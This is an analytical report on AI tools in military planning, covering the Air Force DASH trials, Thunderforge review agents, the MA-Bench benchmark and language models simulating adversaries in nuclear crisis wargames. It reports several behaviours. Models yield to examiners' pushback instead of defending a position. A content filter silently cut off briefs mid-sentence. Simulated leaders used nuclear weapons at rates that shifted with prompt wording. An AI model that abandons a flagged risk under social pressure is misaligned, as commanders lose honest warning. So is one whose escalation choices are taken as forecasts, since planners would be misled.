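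The human planners and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of missiles and jammers with their chances of success. The planners forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The company whose tool scored 97% had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The comparison of 19 minutes with less than one minute does not include the time this work took.

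Some of these conditions are realistic, since tired people also face unfamiliar problems in war, but clean data is less realistic. DASH-3 is good evidence that software can apply a long list of well-prepared constraints more reliably than people who have just read them, but much weaker evidence that it would outperform an experienced staff working with familiar systems.

The trial also did little to show whether the developers had fixed the weather problem from DASH-2. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so organisers announced effects such as airfield closures manually. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but a plan without invented facts can still fail to account for cloud cover. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, called some of the output "about 80% solutions", useful as a starting point.

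The Air Force has not published how many plans it scored, who judged them, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. CADET's designers reported all three for their much smaller trial. The Air Force also has not published scores for the other DASH-3 tools or for people working with a tool. The published comparison is therefore between the best software and typical human performance, and the best of several scores tends to be partly luck.

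Luck alone probably does not explain the gap. Suppose the judges passed 29 of 30 plans from the best tool and 12 of 25 from people, which would give the published percentages. If the plans were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 83% to nearly 100% for the tool and 28% to 69% for people. But plans for the same problem can share a mistake, so the true uncertainty would be greater.

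### Why a valid plan can still be a bad one

*The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, describes the DASH-3 measure as essentially whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and available forces. Judges can check this from the plan and the situation, but to estimate losses they would also need to know how the enemy might respond.

Suppose two plans for bombing a radar site both leave enough fuel for the return flight and use a suitable weapon. One route goes over the sea, with a 5% chance of losing an aircraft, and the other crosses an air-defence belt, with a 40% chance. Both plans are valid, so a tool that always chose the riskier one could score 100%. The score also doesn't account for options given up, such as another mission that needs the same tanker aircraft more.

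A valid plan's results also depend on the enemy, as in the IFPV tests. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues, 2026) tested one friendly plan in each of 50 artificial scenarios. The friendly side won 46 times against a single random enemy response. With the same valid plans, the friendly side won 41 times when the enemy drew eight responses and used the one with the highest quality score. The battles used a simple formula based on Lanchester's equations and no real data, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict results in actual combat. The enemy also chose its response by a general score, not by how much it would damage the particular friendly plan.

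### What the 2026 trials added

After DASH-2, Ohlund said he looked forward to using the next experiment to show risk, along with gains and losses of opportunity and material. He said the DASH-3 tools did factor risk into their plans. The Air Force has not published the risk estimates or any comparison of them with simulated outcomes.

In May 2026 it ran a larger trial, MASH, which combined the decisions from all three DASH trials. One company's tool proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them, and a third's built the plans. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could complete five or six in that time with the software. Air Force and Space Force personnel also looked for faults in the tools' reasoning, but the published account gives no error rate. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that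 analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

Each tool's error rate matters more when tools are linked. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects them along the way, about 91% of the finished plans will be free of errors. If each tool is right 70% of the time, about 34% will be. The Air Force counts 13 steps in developing an executable plan, and at 97% per step about a third of plans would contain an error.

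Another DASH trial followed in July 2026. Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement could change during a run. Ohlund said the experiment focused on game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and that battle managers had to weigh trade-offs in problems with no perfect answer. This trial came closest to the plan Ohlund described in 2025. The published account covers how the crews worked and how heavy their workload was, but it gives no scores for simulated losses, missed opportunities or the accuracy of the software's risk estimates.

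Part of the difficulty is that current command systems have no built-in simulation for exploring courses of action during live operations, as Corbett (2026) notes in *AGAMOTTO*. Without one, a battle manager can check a plan against fuel and weapon tables but has no quick way to see how it might fail against an enemy who reacts. Corbett, at the US Army Cyber Institute, is developing a system to provide this simulation.

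### Who finds 1,800 bad plans?

In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 proposals for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% of 6,000 proposals are valid, 1,800 are invalid. At the 97% validity rate achieved in DASH-3, on a different task, 180 would be invalid. Reading all 6,000 for one minute each would take 100 hours, so 100 people would have to read continuously to keep up with one tool.

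Staff need to avoid choosing a bad plan, but they do not need to find every one. The DASH-2 tools ranked proposals by how well each met the commander's intent, and often gave reasons. A battle manager could therefore read just the top three for each problem, a total of 60 in an hour. Software could also filter out bad plans first. The table below shows the effect of a filter that removes 90% of the bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. These rates are illustrative, and the rows for ranked plans assume that a plan's rank is unrelated to its validity.

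| What the staff reads | Bad plans at 70% validity | Bad plans at 97% validity |
|---|---|---|
| Every proposal | 1,800 of 6,000 | 180 of 6,000 |
| Every proposal that passes the filter | 180 of 4,170 | 18 of 5,547 |
| Top three per problem, no filter | 18 of 60 | About 2 of 60 |
| Top three per problem after the filter | About 3 of 60 | Fewer than 1 of 60 |

Ranking keeps the number of plans to read manageable, but it lowers the share of bad plans among them only if valid plans tend to rank higher. It can also raise that share. If infrared weapons are usually the closest and quickest to use, a program that does not account for clouds may rank them first for every target. On a cloudy day, all 60 plans that the staff reads could have the same fault, while better ones remain unread lower on the list. A filter that also does not account for clouds would not remove the faulty plans.

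A fault that many plans share is easier to fix once someone notices it. One company in DASH-2 could have raised the share of its plans that were valid from about 70% to more than 90% with a single change to its algorithm. In a batch of 6,000 plans, that change would have prevented at least 1,200 of the 1,800 bad ones. Someone who understood infrared sensors could have found the cause from a few examples, but a battle manager in the middle of an operation may have no way to change the software.

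The plans that get past a filter will also tend to be those whose faults are hardest to see. *The Machine Staff* warns that an officer who reviews a polished plan at machine speed has a different task from one who built the plan, and a reviewer prone to automation bias may check it less carefully. The commentary favours smaller headquarters but would keep the officers experienced enough to challenge the software. It also warns that staffs who stop planning for themselves may be unable to plan when the network fails.

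If 70% of the 6,000 plans were valid, a perfect validity filter would still leave 4,200, or about 210 for each problem. The staff would need estimates of each plan's costs to choose among them, which the trials did not score.

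## AI agents that review plans, and a benchmark of what they miss

The DASH tools could propose hundreds of plans for one problem, far more than a staff has time to criticise. An obvious response is to automate the criticism too. Since March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, has funded a prototype called Thunderforge, in which language models look for weaknesses in plans for whole theatres of war. Scale AI, which leads the work, helped publish a benchmark in October 2026 that measures how well language models carry out the first step of planning. The benchmark gives unusually detailed evidence of what such models fail to mention.

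### How Thunderforge works

Microsoft supplies language models for Thunderforge, and Anduril, a defence company, supplies modelling. Defense One (2025) reported that DIU did not disclose the contract's price but said the system would help commanders develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. The first users are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, where DIU already had staff, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

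Thunderforge divides the work among several language-model agents that can use other software. *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, beSpacific's excerpt from an IEEE Spectrum article, describes agents that criticise a war plan from the perspectives of different military domains, run analyses in parallel and flag weaknesses that human planners missed.

Scale AI's white paper *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a system with three layers. At the top layer, planners type questions in ordinary language. At the middle layer, agents turn each question into calls to other software and write up the results. The bottom layer holds the simulators. One of the first is SAFE-SiM, a DARPA system that models operations from the seabed to space faster than real time. For example, a planner might ask what would happen if a port closed for a week. One agent would set up the run and report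 the delay, and another could then rerun the plan with a two-week closure or a different enemy move.

Reruns of this kind would help with a weakness of the staff wargame, which is that its assumptions stay fixed. The Pentagon has hundreds of specialised models, but they need expert operators and can take days to run, so staffs in a crisis often drop modelling first. Scale AI expects agents to let planners run simulations without a specialist. That would save time, but the specialist may be the only person who knows what the simulator assumes about, say, how quickly a port reopens. Rerunning a simulator also can't reveal a consequence it doesn't model, such as an ally closing its airspace.

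Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* that the command was already using a language model to assess courses of action. It tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. In January 2026 Scale AI said that testing was under way at both commands and that plans that update themselves from live sensor data were "not yet a capability". Neither command appears to have published how many weaknesses the agents flagged, how many of those were real, or how many the agents missed.

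As an example of what can go wrong, IEEE Spectrum describes a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. Goodman, who leads the project, said such output seems thoughtful until someone questions the reasoning. A planner could catch this mistake by drawing the route on a map. It would be harder to notice that a plan with a sensible route leaves out the fact that the ship's escort has to abandon another mission.

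### The 36% saving in time

Scale AI advertises one measured benefit, which is faster planning. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page promoting an eBook, offers to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". The company's sales page, *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, applies the figure to mission analysis, which is only one step of planning. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, attributes the figure to independent testing by a "leading defense research organization", which found that teams did mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

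None of these accounts names the organisation, gives the number of teams, explains how quality was judged or makes clear whether the teams used Thunderforge or another Scale AI product. The study does not appear to be public.

The total time saved depends on which version is right. If a staff spends three of its ten planning days on mission analysis, a 36% saving on that step is about one day, or 11% of the total. "36% faster" could also mean the teams worked at 1.36 times the usual speed, which would shorten the step by only 26%.

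Scale AI's memo on wargaming, *Agentic Warfare*, says existing pilots provide "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine and procurement. It asks the deputy defence secretary to require every major wargame that uses AI to compare staffs with and without the new tools on planning speed, COA quality, risk identification and performance under pressure. Steckler (2026), in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly urges the Pentagon to invest in test environments and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail.

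Identifying risks is the measure in the memo most directly related to consequence estimates. To score it, trial organisers would need to know beforehand which risks a competent staff should find.

### MA-Bench: ten crises and 1,257 requirements

In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) drew up such a list for mission analysis. Three of the four researchers work for Scale AI and the fourth for Data Machines. Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises set in real places. In one, Gulf Guardian, the US president has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast after killings of civilians, and the staff must also prepare plans for regime change without beginning to carry them out.

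For each crisis, a model receives ten to twelve documents, such as intelligence summaries, lists of forces and the commander's guidance. Some reports are unconfirmed and some figures conflict. The model has to use these documents to write a brief of up to 3,000 words on 12 subjects, including risks and assumptions.

The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, between 74 and 170 for each crisis. Of these, 1,100 describe a finding that the brief should contain. The other 157 describe a specific mistake, such as treating an Iranian proxy's responsibility as confirmed when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence. For some requirements, the answer is in a single document. Others require the model to combine several facts, and the hardest require it to infer something that no document states.

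A critically important finding is worth 9 points, an important one 5 and a slightly important one 2. A wrong move costs 5 points, or 9 if it is critical. The score is

S = (Σᵢ wᵢmᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼbⱼ) ÷ Σᵢ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the value of finding i, mᵢ is 1 if the brief contains it and 0 if not, vⱼ is the penalty for wrong move j, and bⱼ is 1 if the brief makes that move and 0 if not. Suppose that the experts want three findings, worth 9, 5 and 2 points. A brief contains the findings worth 9 and 2 but makes a wrong move that costs 5. Its score is (11 − 5) ÷ 16 = 0.375. A perfect brief scores 1 and a blank page scores 0.

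A brief can score highly and still omit the plan's most important consequence. The desired findings for an average crisis are worth about 720 points in total, so omitting one critically important finding lowers the score by little more than 0.01. A brief could score 0.98 without mentioning that an ally would probably withdraw its bases, even if that finding should decide the matter.

A language model, GPT-5.6, grades the briefs using the requirements and the correct answers, without access to the source documents. For each brief, it lists the failed items with evidence for each failure, and any item not listed counts as a pass.

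### What the models left out

The best of the twenty models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. That figure counts wrong moves avoided, so even a blank page would get 12%. Muse Spark's briefs contained 59% of the desired findings and scored 0.574 on the weighted formula, while the lowest-scoring model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.302. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest wrong moves, 3.1 per brief, but ranked fifth on the score because it left out more than the leaders. Changing how much the models reasoned before answering changed scores by at most 0.08, and more reasoning did not always raise them.

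Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also pooled the results of sixteen of the models. Those briefs contained 58% of the findings stated in a single document, 49% of those that required combining facts and 33% of those that required inference. The results also varied by subject:

| Part of the brief | Desired findings included | Listed wrong moves made |
|---|---|---|
| Required and prohibited actions | 72% | 21% |
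| Higher headquarters' mission and intent | 66% | 22% |
| Known facts | 49% | 44% |
| Risk | 46% | 24% |
| Assumptions | 42% | 29% |
| Forces and resources | 41% | 28% |
| Information the commander needs before deciding | 31% | Only two moves tested |

Models did best when they could take a statement from an order, and worst when they had to anticipate a decision. For both risk and assumptions, they omitted or inadequately covered more than half of what the experts wanted. If a plan had three serious risks and a model had an independent 46% chance of including each one, it would report all three in about one brief in ten.

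Each brief also contained about four of the listed wrong moves, roughly half of them critical. The rate was high in the section on known facts, where models tended to present unconfirmed reports as settled. This can change an estimate as well as its wording. In the bridge example at the start of this report, a planner who assumes the bridge is standing will put the probability of that at 100% instead of 80%, and Plan A's estimated casualties will fall from 40 to 20.

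About 60% of the failures to include a desired finding were omissions, and fewer than 2% involved incorrect or unsupported content. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the failures by searching the grader's explanations for keywords, which left 28% unsorted. The format makes omissions likely to dominate, because a requirement to include something usually fails when the thing is absent. The grader is not given the documents, so it cannot detect an invented fact unless the experts happened to list it. The benchmark is good evidence that omissions are common, but it probably undercounts incorrect or unsupported content.

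The 3,000-word limit caused some of the omissions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed it, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 0.485 to 0.562, with briefs three times as long. Commanders have good reasons to want short summaries, but a model that shortens a brief has to leave out some costs, and the reader does not see which ones.

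Claude Fable 5.1 produced the largest gaps. Its content filter cut off nine of its 50 briefs in mid-sentence, including every brief on one crisis, with no explanatory message. On the nine crises for which it completed at least one brief, it scored about as well as Claude Opus 5. A staff would notice a brief that stops in mid-sentence but would still have to do the work itself, possibly at short notice.

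### Why a fluent brief can hide a missing cost

In the Gulf Guardian crisis, a paragraph in one document lists seven governments and what each has offered, such as sea patrols or shelter for Cubans, and notes that some are wary of onward migration. One of Claude Opus 5's briefs cites this paragraph three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". The citations point to the right place, but the brief omits some partners' reservations, which could become a political drawback of the operation. Another of the model's briefs on the same crisis names all seven governments within the word limit.

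People usually check a document by asking whether each statement in it is true. This can catch an enemy submarine that a model invented, but not a cost that it left out, because the brief has no sentence about that cost to check. Headings can make the omission harder to notice. The prompt requires a section on risk, so the reader sees several plausible risks under that heading and has no sign that others are missing.

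To find a missing cost, the reader has to work out what the brief should contain, from the source documents or from experience. The documents for a crisis average about 138,000 characters, or roughly 23,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a full-length brief takes 12 minutes to read and the documents take about an hour and a half. A thorough check could therefore use up much of the time the software saved. In MA-Bench, experts had worked out the requirements in advance, but nobody will have done that for a new crisis.

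Using several agents, as Thunderforge does, could reduce the number of missed risks. If one reviewer misses a particular risk 54% of the time, four independent reviewers will all miss it only about 9% of the time. But agents that use the same language model and read the same documents are not independent. A risk that isn't stated in any document will be hard for all of them to find, and giving them different military specialisms may only partly solve this. MA-Bench could test whether using several agents helps, because it scores the finished brief regardless of how a system produced it. The published results cover only single models that received all the documents in one prompt, so they do not include a score for Thunderforge.

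### How much weight the scores can bear

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not ask people to write briefs for comparison, because a planning team needs a week or more for each one. The best model included 62% of the desired findings, but a good staff might include 90% or only 50%, so it is unclear whether the model or the staff would serve a commander better.

Experts also disagreed about what counts as a pass. Four trained planners graded the same 190 items from ten briefs, and their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. They split two against two on 26 items. On the other 164, the AI grader matched the majority 78% of the time, and adding it to the panel barely changed the overall agreement. The grader therefore agrees with planners about as well as they agree with one another, though that agreement is modest.

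The count of wrong moves is less reliable than the count of omissions. In the sample, the majority of planners found a listed mistake in about seven of 42 cases, while the AI grader found one in about 19 of the 42. Confusing wording may explain some of this gap, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues corrected it in 13 items before the main test.

The grading format may also have inflated the figure of four wrong moves per brief. When a brief avoids a mistake, the grader has to list that item as "failed". If the grader leaves it out, the brief loses points for a mistake it did not make.

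The ranking of the models is more reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a grader from another company, put them in nearly the same order, although ten crises are too few to separate models with similar scores.

Mission analysis is also only one step of planning. A model that identifies every risk in the documents may still quantify each one incorrectly, and MA-Bench does not test casualty estimates.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the results. It sells systems built around language models, so low scores for models working alone could help its sales. But the company has released the documents, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so others can regrade the briefs or add briefs written by people.

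### Four models pass the Army War College's oral examination

Language models did better in a test at the US Army War College. In February and March 2026, three faculty panels gave four models the oral examination that senior officers take after their core courses. Examiners choose from 12 opening questions and then follow up however they like. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed without having the course materials. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A, and ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.2 each averaged a B-plus.

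Six of the eight examiners rated the models average or better compared with graduating students. MA-Bench lacks this kind of comparison with humans. However, the ratings relied on the examiners' memory of past students, and all eight examiners knew they were questioning AI. Some examinations lasted only about 15 minutes.

The results are compatible with MA-Bench, in which briefs by Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 36% of the findings that the experts wanted. Gemini 3.1 earned its B-plus in conversation, where an examiner can correct an omission by asking about it. For example, Gemini described Chinese activities in detail but did not use the word "China" until an examiner pressed for it. A commander reading a brief can ask about an omission only if they already suspect that something is missing.

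The faculty also found that all four models gave way under follow-up questions instead of defending a position. When an examiner challenged Claude over a planning error, for example, it replied, "Of course. You're right," though that may have been the correct response. Boyce and colleagues note that students under pressure sometimes give way too. The same tendency could make a model a poor critic of plans, because if an agent flags a risk and withdraws it as soon as a planner objects, the commander may never hear about it.

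They also describe a War College wargame in which an AI system failed to point planners to Taiwan, a critical variable, because the scenario's training data didn't cover it. Officers studying the Pacific would probably have thought of Taiwan without help, but they would have been less likely to notice if the system had left out a shortage at a single fuel depot.

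## Language models as stand-ins for the adversary in a crisis

A brief that leaves out a fuel shortage may cost a force a few days. One that misjudges the enemy's reaction can be wrong about almost everything that follows. Suppose that a navy is considering a blockade. If the other government only protests, the blockade costs 10 casualties, and if it opens fire, the fighting costs 5,000. With a 5% chance of fire, the average is

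0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5,000 = 259.5 casualties,

of which 250 come from the unlikely response. Raising the chance to 10% nearly doubles the average, to 509. Loss tables and fuel records cannot settle which figure is right, because the answer depends on what a few people in another capital decide.

In a staff wargame, the intelligence officer plays the adversary. Since 2023, researchers have also used language models in this role. They describe the adversary's government, its aims and the situation, then ask the model to choose an action, usually from a list. An adjudicator, which may be a person, a set of rules or a second model, decides what happens next, and the next turn begins. After many runs, the share that contain each enemy response can serve as an estimate of its probability, P(e | a, s, H). To compare two plans, a staff would repeat the runs for each one.

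### Early experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations with conflicting goals, all played by the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation wrote a private assessment and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. Each action changed figures such as military capacity by a fixed amount, and GPT-3.5, as adjudicator, summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation ten times for each of five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

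In simulations where language models acted for eight nations over two weeks, each action was scored by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for non-nuclear violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, the average daily score per nation for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. No model de-escalated significantly in any scenario, and all of them built up their forces, although most of the increases in score between the first and last days were not statistically significant. Nuclear attacks were only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but the nations took so many actions that this came to an average of 1.2 attacks per run. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 made none.

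No people played that game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a different one, in which 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a crisis near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o received the same material and simulated whole teams, including their discussions.

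GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts'. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were no closer to the experts by this measure. With only 48 human teams, the test could have missed moderate differences. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, even when the prompt told them to debate, a pattern Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony".

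They also described every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description changed the models' choices significantly. This is a serious problem for anyone simulating a particular adversary. If descriptions that extreme have so little effect, a paragraph about a foreign leader's caution or ambition probably has little effect either, and the simulated leader would make much the same choices as the model's usual player.

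Language models are sometimes less aggressive than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (May 2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which the human players kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a longer contest. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one.

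At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and lost all four of those it played against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won six games out of eight. Payne warns that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

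The game itself also contributed to the high rates of nuclear use. It had a winner and a loser, and in some scenarios the model was told that its opportunity might not come again. In another experiment, described below, GPT-5.2 and other models answered single questions about nuclear crises, and each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Repetition explains some of the difference, since a 2% chance per turn gives about a 28% chance of at least one nuclear use in a 16-turn game. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its games, so the rest of the difference must come from the rules, the scenarios and how each game unfolded.

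### The same crisis in different words

That other experiment, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), is the newest large test of consistency. It has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, with real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered each version of every scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to do nothing, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

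Models gave the same answer all five times to 43% of the escalation prompts, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. In 24% of cases, a model's five answers to the same prompt mixed nuclear threats or strikes with milder choices. The order of the options changed between runs, but this probably explains little of the variation, because the models only slightly preferred any position in the list.

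The 43% is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it five times in a row in only 44% of cases (0.85⁵). But a staff that asked such a model once would get an unusual answer about one time in seven, with no sign that it was unusual. Consistency also doesn't guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and chose nuclear use most often.

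These models' choices did vary with the country they advised. On average, they chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In a smaller check, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. These results are more encouraging than those of the 2024 pacifist test, but citing a government's declared policy doesn't show that a model can predict whether the government would follow it in a crisis.

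Rerunning a prompt can also miss variation that comes from its wording. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five older models recommend actions in free-form text and measured how much the recommendations differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could alter the recommendations more than rerunning the same prompt did.

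The language of the prompt can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the last move of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

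Touchent then took a scenario in which the nuclear power was already winning and added a sentence telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. These are the shares of runs in which it launched:

| Language of the prompt | No instruction | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 0% | 80% | 7% |

Adding an instruction to reason in English, which contained no information about the crisis, more than doubled the launch rate for a prompt already in English. A planner simulating a foreign government has to choose a language and a wording, and these results don't show which choice would best match that government.

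Newer models are still sensitive to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

### Choosing an action and predicting one

In Payne's games, opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. This is the rate at which GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini backed down in one game, though a planner might mistake it for the chance that a nuclear threat would make a real adversary back down. A model's choice when it plays a government is evidence about that government only if someone shows that the model and the government tend to make similar choices.

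Most of these experiments do not test whether a model behaves as the real adversary would. Rivera, Payne, Touchent and Jensen, with their colleagues, compare models with other models or with the same model under different prompts. Lamparth and colleagues compare models with people, but those people were experts playing American officials, not members of a foreign government.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to testing models as adversaries, because its human players represented several countries. It compared six models with students on US graduate programmes in four simulations, including crises over Taiwan and the Arctic. Because the players were students, even perfect agreement would show only that the models could predict students. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions and 16% to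 33% of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match 17% to 33% of the time, and the models did little better than that in the second round, if at all. Part of the drop occurred because a simulated wildfire, which produced the most agreement, had only one round.

In Payne's games, each model had to state a forecast of its opponent's next move. In the games without deadlines, the average errors were 85 to 149 points on a scale that reached 1,000. With a deadline, the forecasts sometimes failed badly. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. Human analysts also rely on an adversary's past restraint and could make the same mistake, but these games tested only how well language models predict other language models.

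*War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) had language models simulate the world wars and proposed judging the simulation by how well it matched documented events. A match may not show that a model can predict a government's behaviour, because the training data of any large model contain many accounts of those wars. If a model playing Germany in 1914 invades Belgium, it may be repeating what Germany did instead of predicting what a government in that position would do. Changing the countries' names helps only if the model can't identify the crisis from its alliances and sequence of events. Telling the model to ignore its knowledge of history does not reliably work, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026).

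Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using a war that began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 points between 27 February and 6 March 2026, around the start of the US and Israeli war with Iran. At each point, they gave the models only news published earlier and asked for probabilities on questions such as whether Iran would retaliate. On 27 February, the day before the strikes began, the models' answers broadly treated the US build-up as preparation for war. But when asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in negotiations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated that approach by Washington as much less likely.

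Across the 42 questions, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals and disputes among many parties, which matter most when simulating a government. The test covers only one war, and the researchers wrote the questions after the fighting had started, so a question could suggest a possibility that an analyst at the time might have missed. It also asked the models to forecast as outside observers. Public research appears to lack a corresponding test for role-play, in which a model plays a government in a new crisis and researchers compare its choices with what that government did. Any such test is useful only for a short time, because later models will have the crisis in their training data.

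### The case for simulated players

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that AI players would make games cheaper and widen the range of views that planners consider. Supporters do not need the players to be accurate forecasters to make this case. A typical US government game costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Good players are hard to book, especially Russians or Chinese with government connections. Designers also tend to write one scenario that leads to war, but with language models they could play many games from different starting points for the price of one. One of the essay's three writers works for Scale AI, which sells such systems.

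Using language models to suggest how an adversary might respond is sensible, because a planner can judge a proposed response without knowing how likely it is. If a simulated government responds to a blockade by seizing a third country's ships, the staff can check whether the plan would still work. The suggestion is useful even if the model produces it in one run out of 200.

However, it isn't clear that the models much widen the range of enemy responses that planners consider. Across 21 games, Payne's models never offered even a minor concession, so a staff relying on them might not prepare for an adversary who offers a deal. The simulated teams in the 2024 Taiwan game hardly argued. But Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation choices between 27 of the 28 pairs of models, which suggests that using several models would add more variety than rerunning one. None of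 these studies measured whether planners with a simulated adversary considered more responses than planners without one. An experiment could test this by giving a simulated adversary to half of a group of staffs and counting the distinct enemy responses that each staff examined.

A fixed list of actions can also narrow the range of responses. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions to them. Free-form answers avoid this restriction but are harder to adjudicate. To help with adjudication, Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* connects language models to the combat simulator AFSIM, which calculates the physical results of their moves. This may improve estimates of what happens after an adversary fires a missile without improving predictions of whether it would fire.

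*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) raises the broader objection that leaders in a crisis often have to see it from the opponent's position, understand the non-material harms of war, or slow events down until tempers cool. A model can write fluently about all three, but Payne suggests that it may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. It is unclear whether this matters for prediction, since a model could in principle forecast a frightened leader's choices without feeling afraid.

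### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred opinions

Suppose that a simulated government retaliates in 90 of 100 runs. The usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way, but it covers only the uncertainty about how often this model, given this prompt, produces retaliation. If the real government has a 40% chance of retaliating, 10,000 runs will narrow the margin but still give an estimate near 90%.

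Like review agents built on one model, the runs tend to share the same mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two runs, then n runs carry about as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. With 100 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about nine. These correlations are illustrative, because measuring the real one would require many crises with known outcomes.

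Human experts share mistakes too, especially if they trained together and read the same intelligence reports. Players on one team also influence each other, so the 214 experts in the Taiwan game produced only 48 team decisions. But a staff can recruit people who disagree and ask them why.

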